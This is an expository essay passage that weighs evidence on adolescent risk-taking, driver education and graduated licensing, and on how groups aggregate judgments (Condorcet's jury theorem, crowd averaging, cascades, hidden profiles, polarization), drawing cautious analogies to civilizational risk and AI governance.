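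This favours the Life-span Wisdom Model, though the survey measured each trait crudely, with only two questions, such as whether people sometimes do dangerous things just for fun. Average self-regulation also fell between ages 11 and 15, from 6.05 to 5.26 on a scale from 2 to 8, whereas the dual-systems model predicts a steady rise. The most delinquent group had both the highest sensation seeking and the lowest self-regulation, so each trait may have contributed to delinquency separately.

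Hunter and colleagues tested whether control matters more than age. They examined 73 people, aged 15 to 35 at the start, in two sessions about two and a half years apart on average. In one task, players saw 25 covered tiles and had to guess which of two colours was in the majority. They could uncover as many tiles as they liked but lost ten points for each one. Impulsive players guessed early. To measure control, the researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes while people switched between simple sorting tasks. Participants whose brain signal of control grew stronger between the two sessions became less impulsive, whatever their age.

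The result agrees with the Life-span Wisdom Model, but it is fragile. It was the only positive finding in eight tests of whether control, or a change in control, predicted later changes in behaviour. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 34% of the time. Reaction times, the other measure of control, showed no such link. The brain signal was also larger in younger participants, so a stronger signal may reflect greater effort rather than better control.

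### The problem with gap scores

Researchers also disagree about how to measure an imbalance. Let *S* be sensation seeking and *C* be control, both on the same scale. A general formula for risk-taking is

risk = *a* + *b*₁*S* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*SC*

Here *a* is a baseline, *b*₁ is how much risk-taking rises with sensation seeking, and *b*₂, which should be negative, is how much it changes with control. The last term is an interaction, meaning the effect of one trait depends on the level of the other. If *b*₃ is negative, sensation seeking raises risk-taking less in people with strong control.

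Many researchers have taken an interaction between the drive for sensation and control as evidence of imbalance, but they do not always find one. Meisel and colleagues describe two studies in which a strong drive for sensation predicted drug use or delinquency only in adolescents with weak control. Hunter and colleagues report that Duell and colleagues, using a much larger international sample of people aged 10 to 30, found that drive and control each had an effect but did not interact.

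An interaction between sensation seeking and control is different from a gap between them. Meisel and colleagues imagine three teenagers, Bill, Bob and Barbara, whose sensation seeking exceeds their control by exactly 0.3. Bill is high on both traits, Bob is near the average and Barbara is low. With plausible numbers in the formula, their predicted risk-taking is 0.68, 0.58 and 0.43. If only the gap mattered, all three would have the same score.

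The obvious alternative is to subtract *C* from *S* and see whether the difference predicts risk-taking. Meisel and colleagues consider this the best method that anyone had used until then, provided that the data meet certain conditions. However, a gap score can predict risk-taking even when only the separate effects are at work. Suppose that *b*₁ is 0.3, *b*₂ is −0.3 and *b*₃ is zero. Then

risk = *a* + 0.3*S* − 0.3*C* = *a* + 0.3(*S* − *C*)

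In this example, the gap between sensation seeking and impulse control predicts risk-taking perfectly, yet one more point of sensation seeking adds 0.3 to a person's risk-taking whether their impulse control is strong or weak. Real data can look like this. When Vazsonyi and Ksinan used a gap score to predict deviant behaviour, the separate effects of sensation seeking and impulse control were 0.23 and −0.25. Meisel and colleagues count the similar size of these effects as a strength, because a gap score assumes it. But when the effects are so similar in size, the gap adds almost nothing beyond the separate effects of the two traits.

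A gap score can predict risk-taking even when self-control has no effect on it. Suppose that risk-taking depends on sensation seeking, with a correlation of 0.40, and not on self-control. If sensation seeking and self-control are uncorrelated and vary equally, risk-taking will still correlate at 0.40/√2, or about 0.28, with the gap between them. A researcher who looked only at the gap could report this as evidence of imbalance. The problem gets worse if sensation seeking varies much more than self-control, because the gap then mostly reflects sensation seeking.

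Meisel and colleagues recommend newer methods that correct gap scores for measurement error and follow them over time, but acknowledge that even these scores cannot show an effect beyond that of the two traits. In their own sample of 387 adolescents in New York State, neither the size of the gap at ages 12 to 14 nor its growth over those years was related to drinking or marijuana use up to age 20. Earlier studies of the same sample had tested the traits separately or looked for an interaction between them, and had found links with substance use and rule-breaking. The study stopped measuring the two traits at age 14, before the gap should peak according to the model, so the result is more a warning about methods than a refutation of the model.

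To show that imbalance itself matters, researchers would need to find a pattern that the separate effects of sensation seeking and control cannot produce, such as risk-taking that jumps once sensation seeking exceeds control. There is good evidence that sensation seeking rises in adolescence and later falls, that control on average matures later, and that both traits are related to risk-taking. It is still unclear whether the imbalance has its own effect, and a harmful imbalance appears to be uncommon in the Zurich data. None of these studies tested a way to improve judgment, so their evidence passes none of the five tests.

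### Power minus wisdom

People who say that humanity is in danger because its power has outrun its wisdom also rely on a gap score. Suppose that power grows from 1 to 4 to 9 over three periods, while wisdom grows from 1 to 2 to 3, and that danger is always twice as large as power. The gap then grows from 0 to 2 to 6 as danger grows from 2 to 8 to 18, even though wisdom has no effect on danger. Making such a civilization wiser would narrow the gap without making anyone safer.

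The history that Sagan and Ord describe is ambiguous in the same way. Nuclear weapons created a new danger, and would have done so whether wisdom was growing, shrinking or unchanged. The rise in danger since 1945 is therefore weak evidence that a lag in wisdom caused it.

Psychologists can compare daring teenagers who have strong self-control with equally daring ones who have little. They can also put two traits on the same scale by comparing each person with the rest of the sample. There is no sample of civilizations from which to build such a scale for power and wisdom.

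Subtracting wisdom from power would give strange answers even if both were measured on a common scale. A small band of foragers with little of either could have the same gap as a nuclear-armed world with a great deal of both, but a mistake by the foragers would do far less damage. Writers who worry about power without wisdom may have an interaction in mind, in which bad judgment does more harm when people have more power. That is plausible, and it can be true even if nobody can say how far wisdom is behind.

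The practical question is whether better judgment reduces danger at a given level of power. The Cuban Missile Crisis is some evidence that it can, because the arsenals were the same before and after Kennedy decided against the strike he had agreed to in advance. One episode can't show how large the effect is or whether anyone could produce it on purpose.

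## What makes young people safer, and whether it carries over to civilizations

Driving offers some of the best evidence on whether young people can gain good judgment faster than by just getting older, because police record crashes, beginners start at different ages, and governments have tried both teaching young drivers and restricting them. Crash rates are highest when people first drive alone and fall fastest over the first six months or 1,000 miles, according to *Learning to Drive Safely* (Simons-Morton and Ehsani, 2016). People who start later crash less at first, so maturity helps. But beginners of every age crash most at the start, which suggests that some of what makes a driver safe comes only from driving.

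### Lessons and restrictions

Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues (2021) examined seven systematic reviews of driver education in *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* and concluded that courses improve knowledge and driving performance but do not reduce crashes or injuries. One of the seven reviews pooled three randomised trials of courses in schools. Students who took a course had 3% more crashes than the others, with a margin of error from 2% fewer to 8% more. The courses also led teenagers to get their licences earlier, which put more beginners on the road.

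Driving lessons may reduce crashes, but only briefly. A trial in DeKalb, Georgia, published in 1983, has long been the main evidence against professional lessons. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2011 reanalysis of the trial, in which trained students had 13.1% fewer crashes in their first six months. The advantage had disappeared a year or two later. Driver education therefore passes the gain test but fails the persistence test and, on most of the evidence, the outcome test.

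Simons-Morton and Ehsani suggest why. Most beginners can steer, turn and stop well enough after about six hours of practice. Learning to judge other drivers' intentions, or to pay attention on a dull road, takes far longer. An instructor or parent also chooses the route and steps in when something goes wrong, which hides what the learner can't yet do. Learners rarely crash under supervision, and their crash rate jumps as soon as they drive alone.

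Measures that rely less on a driver's judgment have a better record. Fisa, Musukuma and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, surveyed 35 reviews and found no evidence that educating licensed drivers prevents crashes. Replacing junctions with roundabouts was associated with 30% to 50% fewer crashes. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver control a skidding car, cut single-vehicle crashes by 49%.

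Graduated licensing restricts beginners instead of relying on lessons. A teenager first drives with a parent or another experienced adult, then alone but with limits on night driving and young passengers, and finally without restrictions. Salam, Arshad and colleagues (2016), in *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents*, pooled five studies and found 19% fewer accidents under such schemes. They graded this evidence as low-quality because only two studies were randomised and the other three compared accidents before and after a change.

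Comparisons of American states give similar results. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* reports that fatal crash rates at ages 15 to 17 were 30% lower under laws that experts rated good than under laws they rated poor. The analysis adjusted for other changes in road safety using crash rates at ages 30 to 59. NIH's *Graduated drivers licensing programs reduce fatal teen crashes* (2011) reports a smaller reduction of 8% to 14% at ages 16 and 17.

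Restrictions on night driving can reduce crashes by keeping teenagers off the road, without making them better drivers. If the restrictions only postpone the dangerous part of learning, crashes should rise once they end, and there is some evidence that they do. Under graduated licensing, fatal crashes were 26% less common among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more common among 18-year-olds, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers*. MDedge gives the same study's estimates as numbers of crashes: 1,348 fewer at 16 since 1996 and 1,086 more at 18, so the increase offset about four-fifths of the reduction.

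*Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* mentions another explanation, which some experts hold. In most states the rules apply only to beginners under 18, so teenagers may wait until they turn 18 and then start driving with no restrictions and little practice. If so, the problem is that the rules are tied to age instead of experience.

The Australian state of Queensland applies its main rules to new drivers up to age 25, so they are much harder to avoid by waiting to get a licence. In 2007 it lengthened the learner stage to a year, required 100 hours of supervised practice and limited the number of young passengers at night. Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues (2018), in *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*, found that crashes per licensed novice then fell by 13.1% a year. But driving was getting safer for others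 too. Relative to all drivers, novices' crashes fell by only 3.0% a year, and their fatal and serious-injury crashes, which the change was meant to reduce, did not fall.

On this evidence, graduated licensing probably passes the outcome test for the youngest drivers, but nobody has shown that it improves their judgment. Simons-Morton and Ehsani point out that researchers still can't tell how much of the benefit comes from extra practice, from later licensing and from driving less.

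### The Ohio drivers

Ohio used to have an unusually sharp contrast between its rules for younger and older beginners. Applicants under 18 had to take 24 hours of classes and eight hours of professional lessons, practise for another 50 hours, and hold a learner's permit for at least six months. They also faced restrictions after passing the test. At 18 all these requirements disappeared. Walshe and colleagues followed 136,643 people under 25 who first took the road test in 2018:

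| Age when licensed | Full training and restrictions? | Crashes per 1,000 drivers in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Yes | 129.7 |
| 17 | Yes | 158.3 |
| 18 | No | 179.9 |
| 19–20 | No | 156.2 |
| 21–24 | No | 130.5 |

The 16-year-olds had the fewest crashes, about as few as beginners aged 21 to 24, so immaturity can't be the whole explanation for dangerous driving. Age still seems to matter, because crash rates fell steadily from 18 on among the older beginners, hardly any of whom had taken the training.

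But people choose when to apply for a licence, so the groups differed in more than the rules. Lessons and fees cost $400 to $550, which may lead poorer teenagers to wait, and new drivers from the poorest and least educated tenth of neighbourhoods crashed more often than those from the top tenth (176.1 against 98.4 per 1,000). The raw crash rate was 28% lower for people licensed at 16 than for those licensed at 18. The difference falls to 23% after adjusting for neighbourhood income and education, and to 19% when Walshe and colleagues also adjust for time with a permit, failed tests and test scores. That last adjustment may remove part of the real effect, since the rules are supposed to produce longer practice and better skills.

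A bigger problem is that nobody recorded how far these people drove. If the 16-year-olds drove 28% fewer miles than the 18-year-olds, which is quite possible given the limits on when they could drive, the two groups had the same crash rate per mile. The study also can't separate the effect of the training from that of the restrictions, because only 0.8% of applicants aged 18 or over had completed the training. The gap between 16- and 18-year-olds was widest in the first two months and faded in the second half of the year, which looks more like an early advantage than a lasting difference in judgment.

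Ohio has since made a better study possible. WFMJ's *Ohio will require stricter driver training for those 18 to 20* reports that from 30 September 2025 the state would require the training of all applicants under 21. One statistic behind the change was that 34% of the teenagers at fault in fatal crashes the year before had received no driver education (WYSU, 2025), but this is weak evidence without knowing what share of all teenage drivers had received none. Researchers can now compare 18- to 20-year-olds before and after the change, with slightly older beginners as a control group. They will have to watch for people who put off driving until they turn 21.

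### Beliefs about harm and habits of thought

Restrictions keep young people away from danger, whereas information might change what they do when they encounter it. Romer and colleagues complain that theories of an imbalance in the teenage brain leave adults little to do except shield teenagers from risk. They cite an American survey that has asked about drug use since 1975 as evidence that teenagers respond to information. Use of tobacco, alcohol and marijuana has declined over that time. Fewer teenagers used a drug in years when they saw it as more harmful, with correlations of −0.83 for alcohol, −0.80 for cigarettes and −0.63 for marijuana.

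These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Any two things that drift in opposite directions for four decades will be strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other. Prices and laws also changed over the same period. Not smoking may itself affect what teenagers believe about the harm, because those who don't smoke have no reason to play it down. Without a comparison group, the trends pass none of the five tests.

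Still, the drug figures count against the idea that biology fixes how many risks teenagers take. Teenage brains can hardly have changed much since 1975, yet teenagers now take fewer of these particular risks. The decline came from their surroundings or from what they knew, and a society can change both. This makes the figures more relevant to civilizations than evidence about how one person matures is.

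Psychologists have also tried to change how people reason. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* describes experiments in which Ethan Kross and Igor Grossmann asked Americans with polarised views to think about the election of a president they opposed. Half, chosen at random, took the viewpoint of an American living in the United States, and the other half took that of an Icelander living in Iceland. Those who imagined being Icelanders became humbler about what they knew, more aware that the situation could change, and more willing to discuss politics with people from the other side.

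Grossmann and other colleagues later tested a longer exercise, a month-long diary about each day's most significant experience. People who wrote about themselves in the third person reasoned more wisely about personal conflicts at the end of the month than at the beginning. Other ways of gaining distance may work too. *Awe and Wise Reasoning* reports that awe helped Chinese participants reason more wisely about other people's conflicts.

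These experiments pass the gain test, and the diary study suggests that the effect can outlast a single sitting. But their scores are much less objective than a count of crashes. On one common scale, described in *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, people rate from 1 to 5 how much they thought about things such as what both sides of a conflict might have in common. Researchers have checked the scale against observers' ratings, but people who have just practised taking a distant view may still report more of it because they know it is expected. Driver education is a reason for caution, since it improved nearly everything except the crash rate. To show that training in wise reasoning does better, researchers would need to follow people for years and count something like broken contracts or lawsuits.

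### Advice for a young civilization

Someone who accepts the dual-systems model, in which the drive for excitement matures before self-control, might advise a young civilization to limit its exposure to danger until its self-control has matured. The Life-span Wisdom Model, in which risk-taking brings experience, might instead support gaining experience in stages, starting with mistakes the civilization can survive. Graduated licensing limits new drivers' exposure to danger while they gain experience in stages, so its success doesn't favour either theory.

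A recent proposal for AI is mainly of the first kind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Companies would loosen these limits only after showing they have adequate safeguards. Replying for OpenAI's rival Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he objected that OpenAI's suggested yardstick, how well a model predicts text, leaves out the later training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems.

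Limiting exposure to risk makes sense for teenagers because they mature with time. A 16-year-old will probably have better self-control at 20 simply because the brain keeps developing. Civilizations have no such built-in development. If governments delay a dangerous technology for twenty years but don't study it or agree on rules in that time, they will face it with much the same judgment as before. A delay may still be worthwhile, but its value depends on how people use it.

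Adults also supervise teenagers. The young driver in Ohio has a parent in the passenger seat, an examiner who has tested many beginners, and a state that can take the licence away. Humanity has no such supervisor, so it has to write its own rules, judge whether it has met them, and enforce that judgment on its most powerful members. Governments can inspect one another's weapons and regulate companies, which helps, but this is more like teenagers testing one another than an experienced examiner testing them.

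Anyone studying civilizations also has only a single case to learn from. Even with first-year crash records for 123,294 drivers, Walshe and colleagues could not tell which of Ohio's rules worked.

Some errors leave no chance to learn from experience. Most driving mistakes do little harm. Even in Ohio's worst age group, more than four in five drivers got through the first year without a reported crash, although a crash counted if it did $1,000 of damage. When a driver does die, others survive to learn from it. A large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might leave nobody able to do better next time.

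Staged experience therefore suits some dangers much better than others. Drug companies can test a new medicine on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands, because what harms one person may well harm others, but no government can prepare for a nuclear war by fighting smaller ones first. Even where safe stages exist, they can create false confidence. Learner drivers look competent until they drive alone, so success under supervision is weak evidence that anyone is ready for the next stage.

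The adolescence comparison is a fair way to express the worry that power and judgment can grow at different speeds. It also draws attention to research with useful warnings, for instance that a course can raise test scores without preventing accidents, or that redesigning a junction may save more lives than trying to improve its drivers. These findings suggest what to test in a society, but the comparison adds no evidence that similar measures would work there.

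The comparison with teenagers also can't support the hope that humanity will grow out of its dangers, because humanity lacks what makes that hope reasonable for a teenager. But humanity can pass on knowledge and redesign its institutions. Anyone who expects it to become wiser has to show that these abilities can do for humanity what growing up does for a teenager.

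## When groups judge better than their members

One of the easier things for a civilization to redesign in its institutions is how a group turns many opinions into one decision. A court can use three judges or twelve jurors, and a committee can vote before or after it talks. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians have been working out which arrangements are more accurate, and psychologists have tested many of the ideas in the laboratory.

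### Majority votes and shared mistakes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, analysed a group that votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer. He assumed that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. Three voters reach the right answer if all of them are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.6, these add up to 0.648. For any odd number *n* of voters,

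P(correct majority) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The sum runs over every possible majority, from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If eleven voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, and that figure approaches 100% as the group grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem. By the same theorem, if each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, and larger groups do worse still.

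Independence is a stronger condition than it sounds. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they may still have heard the same witness or learned the same method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out. If the witness lied convincingly, many of them will make the same mistake. Suppose that the evidence is sound in 80% of cases, when each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, when each voter is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but large groups now do much worse than Condorcet's theorem predicts:

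| Number of voters | Each right 60% of the time, independent | Each right 40% of the time, independent | Each right 60% of the time, evidence sometimes misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 80% |

Misleading evidence hardly affects a group of eleven, but it keeps larger groups from exceeding 80% accuracy, because a large majority follows the evidence even when it misleads. According to *Odds Law* (2026), such a ceiling exists only when shared circumstances can make voters worse than a coin toss. If those circumstances only add noise, the majority still approaches certainty as the group grows, but more slowly. The paper also calculates that if the correlation between voters' errors is γ, the average of *n* votes varies as much as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.1,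 the average of a thousand votes is about as stable as that of ten independent ones.

Unanimity is also less reassuring when advisers' errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. At a correlation of 0.2, they were all wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5, once in 66.

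Restricting the theorem to cases in which voters share the same evidence may make their remaining errors independent, but in some of those cases the evidence is misleading and the voters are no longer better than a coin toss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore drops the claim that huge groups are infallible and defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable. Even this requires voters to be right more often than not. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that, for independent voters about whom nothing is known, Condorcet's conclusion is very unlikely to hold. Giving better judges more votes makes it almost certain to hold, but a society can do this only if it knows who the better judges are.

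### Averages and the spread of guesses

For questions with a numerical answer, a group can average its members' guesses. If *T* is the truth and *m* is the average guess, then

(*m* − *T*)² = average of (guess − *T*)² − average of (guess − *m*)²

The squared error of a group's average guess equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their guesses, measured as their average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 150. Their squared errors are 400, 0 and 2,500, which average about 967. Their average guess is 110, and the squared distances from it are 900, 100 and 1,600, which average about 867. The difference is 100, which is the group's squared error, since its guess is off by 10.

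The spread can't be negative, so on this measure a group is never worse than its average member. It can easily be worse than its best member, who in this example was exactly right. A wider spread helps only if bigger individual errors don't offset it, so the identity doesn't prove that diverse opinions make groups more accurate, as people sometimes claim. If the third person guesses 170 instead of 150, the spread rises from 867 to 1,489, but the group's squared error also rises, from 100 to 278.

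In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page made a bolder claim for diversity, based on simulations in which randomly picked teams of problem solvers beat teams of the best individual solvers on average. Each solver searched for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle, using three step lengths, such as 1, 5 and 11. It looked that many places ahead, moved if the value there was higher, and stopped when none of the three steps helped. Team members worked in relay, each starting where another had stopped. The best individual solvers made weaker teams because they had similar step lengths and got stuck in the same places.

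Hong and Page also proved a theorem to the same effect. It requires that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver in the pool can do better. A large enough random team will then almost certainly include someone to help at each sticking point, so it will find the best answer. The team of "the best", however, ends up as copies of a single solver, who sometimes gets stuck. In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the conclusion does little more than restate the assumptions. This is a fair criticism of the theorem, because the members of a real committee of experts are not identical.

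The simulations have a different flaw. Their values are random, so skill in one part of the circle doesn't predict skill elsewhere, and choosing a team at random loses hardly any expertise. Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues showed in 2019 that the result depends on this randomness. On smoother landscapes, where nearby answers have similar values, teams of the best solvers could do better than random teams. So Hong and Page's work is a reason to avoid experts who all think alike, but it doesn't show that diversity generally matters more than ability.

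### Following the people in front

People's judgments can stop being independent even when nobody tries to persuade anyone. In 1992 Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described informational cascades, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. In a simple version, people take turns choosing between two options. Each person has a private clue that is right 60% of the time and can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues.

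1. The first person follows her clue.
2. If the second person's clue agrees with her choice, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and suppose that he then follows his own clue.
3. If the first two chose the same option, a third person should join them even if her own clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one.
4. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her clue. The fourth person is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after that.

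If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. A pair agrees on the right option with probability 0.36 and on the wrong one with probability 0.16, so a cascade is right 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, of the time. A queue of a million people does no better, even though everyone in it behaves sensibly, whereas eleven people who vote on their clues in private are right 75% of the time. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reproduced cascades in a laboratory in 1997 by having people draw coloured balls from an urn and announce their guesses in turn.

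A single piece of public evidence can reverse a cascade, because everyone in it knows that it may be based on only two clues. The obvious precaution is to have people record their own judgment before they see anyone else's.

### Evidence that nobody mentions

In a model from Bauer and Haret (2026), *You All Need to Hear This*, a group can judge worse when its members share their evidence as well as their conclusions, though we would expect sharing to help. For example, there might be 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for the better of two options and 40 for the worse. Each member of a large group starts with a random handful and supports the option with more evidence in that handful. Members who disagree with the majority then reveal all the evidence they have for their own side, and everyone reconsiders.

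The first vote is almost always right, because most handfuls favour the better option. What happens next depends on the size of the handful, which has to be an odd number for the proof:

- With up to 40 pieces each, the group ends up wrong. The losing minority reveals all 40 pieces for the worse option. Nobody holds more than 40 for the better one, so its supporters give way. With no one left to object, the rest of the evidence for the better option never comes out.
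- With 41 to about 65 pieces, the group switches to the worse option and then back again. A few well-informed people hold out against the new majority and reveal the evidence for the better option.
- With about 69 or more, most people know enough to keep their original view, and the group stays right.

Bauer and Haret consider the smallest handfuls the most realistic case and acknowledge that the model leaves out strategy and people's ability to reject evidence. The group fails because only dissenters speak. If the majority also had to present its evidence, all 100 pieces would become public and the group would choose correctly. A chair who asks only whether anyone disagrees is using a similar rule.

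In real groups, the evidence that goes unmentioned is often what only one member knows. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with groups of four students choosing a student president from three candidates, one of whom had more good points than the others. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers divided the information so that no member could see that this candidate was best, although the four together could have worked it out. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate.

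Chance explains part of this. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four know then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. The discussion therefore mostly covers what everyone already knew. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information.

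### Seeing other people's guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested the simplest kind of influence, in which people only see one another's answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle, answered every question five times, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between answers, students saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or nothing, depending on the question.

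The true number of murders was 198, but the plain average of the first guesses was 838 because a few people guessed far too high. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives less weight to extreme ones. The geometric mean was 174. So even the basic claim that crowds are wise depends on choosing a suitable kind of average, and in practice someone has to choose it without knowing the answer.

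When students saw others' answers, their guesses moved closer together, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. As the range of guesses narrowed, the truth ended up nearer its edge, so the range became a worse guide for an outsider. The students also became more confident. A government that consulted such a group might mistake its near-agreement for certainty.

The study's title overstates its results. By the identity above, if the spread of guesses falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall too. Simon Farrell reanalysed the data in 2011 and confirmed that individuals had improved. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron gave another reason for doubt in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014): earlier studies had found that people's estimates improved when they received statistics or arguments from the rest of their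 group.

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola published a larger experiment that helps explain the conflict. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) includes a version of it. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities in pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants guessed three times. Some were in networks of 40 and saw their contacts' average guess between rounds. In some of these networks everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. A control group saw no one's guesses.

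In the equal networks, the spread of guesses fell by 43%, consistent with the Zurich study. But the average individual error also fell by 23%, and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. The control group's average did not improve. Becker attributes the difference from Zurich to the earlier study's small size, which made it likely to miss such an improvement.

The group improved because people with accurate first guesses changed them less. A standard model of influence, due to the statistician Morris DeGroot, shows how this works. In each round, a person's new guess is

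α × own guess + (1 − α) × average guess of contacts

where α is the weight that person gives to his or her own opinion. Take the three people who guessed 80, 100 and 150, and let each see the other two's average. If all three have the same α, they eventually agree on 110, the average of their first guesses. If the person who guessed 100 uses an α of 0.8 and the others use 0.5, they settle on about 107, closer to the truth. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* builds on the same tendency by giving more weight to people who resist influence.

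Networks with one dominant person did not reliably improve. When that person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and when it pulled the other way, the error rose by 19%. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, regards this concentration of influence as the main network property that determines a crowd's accuracy. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people, found that the effect of influence also depends on how the first guesses are distributed.

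These findings all concern numerical estimates. When people choose between two answers, the more confident seem to be more accurate only if the majority is already right. Becker therefore suspects that discussion may strengthen a wrong majority instead of correcting it. This is a serious limitation, since many public decisions are between yes and no.

### Small groups within a large crowd

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which people could discuss their answers. At a public event in Buenos Aires in 2015, 5,180 people took part from their seats. Working alone, they first answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with a minute for each. Finally, they answered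 all eight alone again.

The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first guesses. But a single group's answer was not significantly better than the average of its five members' first guesses. The advantage appeared only when the researchers combined answers from at least three groups. Discussion brought people within a group closer together but moved different groups further apart, so the groups' mistakes were more likely to cancel out.

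Two features of the experiment call for caution. Only 280 of roughly 950 groups handed in complete answers, and these may have been the more careful ones. Every group also discussed the same four questions, which may have been easier to improve on than the other four. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025) addressed the second problem in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds* by randomly choosing which questions each group discussed. They put 500 people into online chatrooms in groups of four. On a standardised scale, the groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72, compared with 1.18 for the average of their members' first guesses.

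The chat records also showed that some groups pooled their guesses while others broke the problem into parts. For example, treating the Eiffel Tower as a 100-storey building with 3.5 metres per storey gives 350 metres, about 20 too many. Groups that broke problems down more were more accurate, although their members had started out no better than anyone else. To test whether the method was responsible, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told 30 randomly chosen groups to break problems down and another 30 to combine their guesses. The first 30 made smaller errors, but the difference was modest and only just significant. In a third experiment, people who broke problems down together improved more than people who did so alone.

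### When discussion makes groups more extreme

Groups often take a more extreme position after discussion than their members held on average before it. Psychologists call this group polarization and have studied it since 1961, when James Stoner found that groups of management students recommended riskier choices than the same students had made alone. A group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, so its members hear mostly reasons to lean further. They may also want to seem at least as committed as everyone else.

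David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie showed this effect with political questions in a Colorado experiment published in 2007. Residents of liberal Boulder and of conservative Colorado Springs met in separate small groups to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups mostly became more conservative, and views within each group became more alike.

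The same tendency helped in Buenos Aires, where Navajas and colleagues saw groups move apart. Those groups were people who happened to sit near one another, and the researchers combined answers from many of them. Averaging cancels the exaggerations only if groups lean in different directions. If a country took advice only from groups like those in Boulder, or only from ones like those in Colorado Springs, the exaggerations would not cancel. Organisers of deliberative polls try to avoid this by using random samples and balanced briefing material.

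Polarization is sometimes reasonable. Members who hear several good arguments that are new to them have reason to become more confident. But they may count arguments as new evidence when the group produced them only because of how it leaned at the start.

### Can a group have general intelligence?

The experiments described so far each tested one kind of task. In 2010, Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues asked whether some groups are better than others at most tasks, as some individuals are. They gave 699 people in groups of two to five a range of tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. In the first of two studies, a single statistical factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for about 43% of the variation in scores.

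A group's score on the factor predicted how well it did at a later, harder task, such as playing draughts against a computer. The average intelligence of its members was a much weaker predictor. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when they shared the talking more evenly.

Two critiques appeared in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several samples and argued that the evidence for a single factor was weak. For instance, groups that made little effort on every task could create correlations unrelated to ability. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three new studies with 312 people. They found that groups differed in general ability, but the intelligence of individual members explained about 80% of the difference, and taking turns had no detectable effect.

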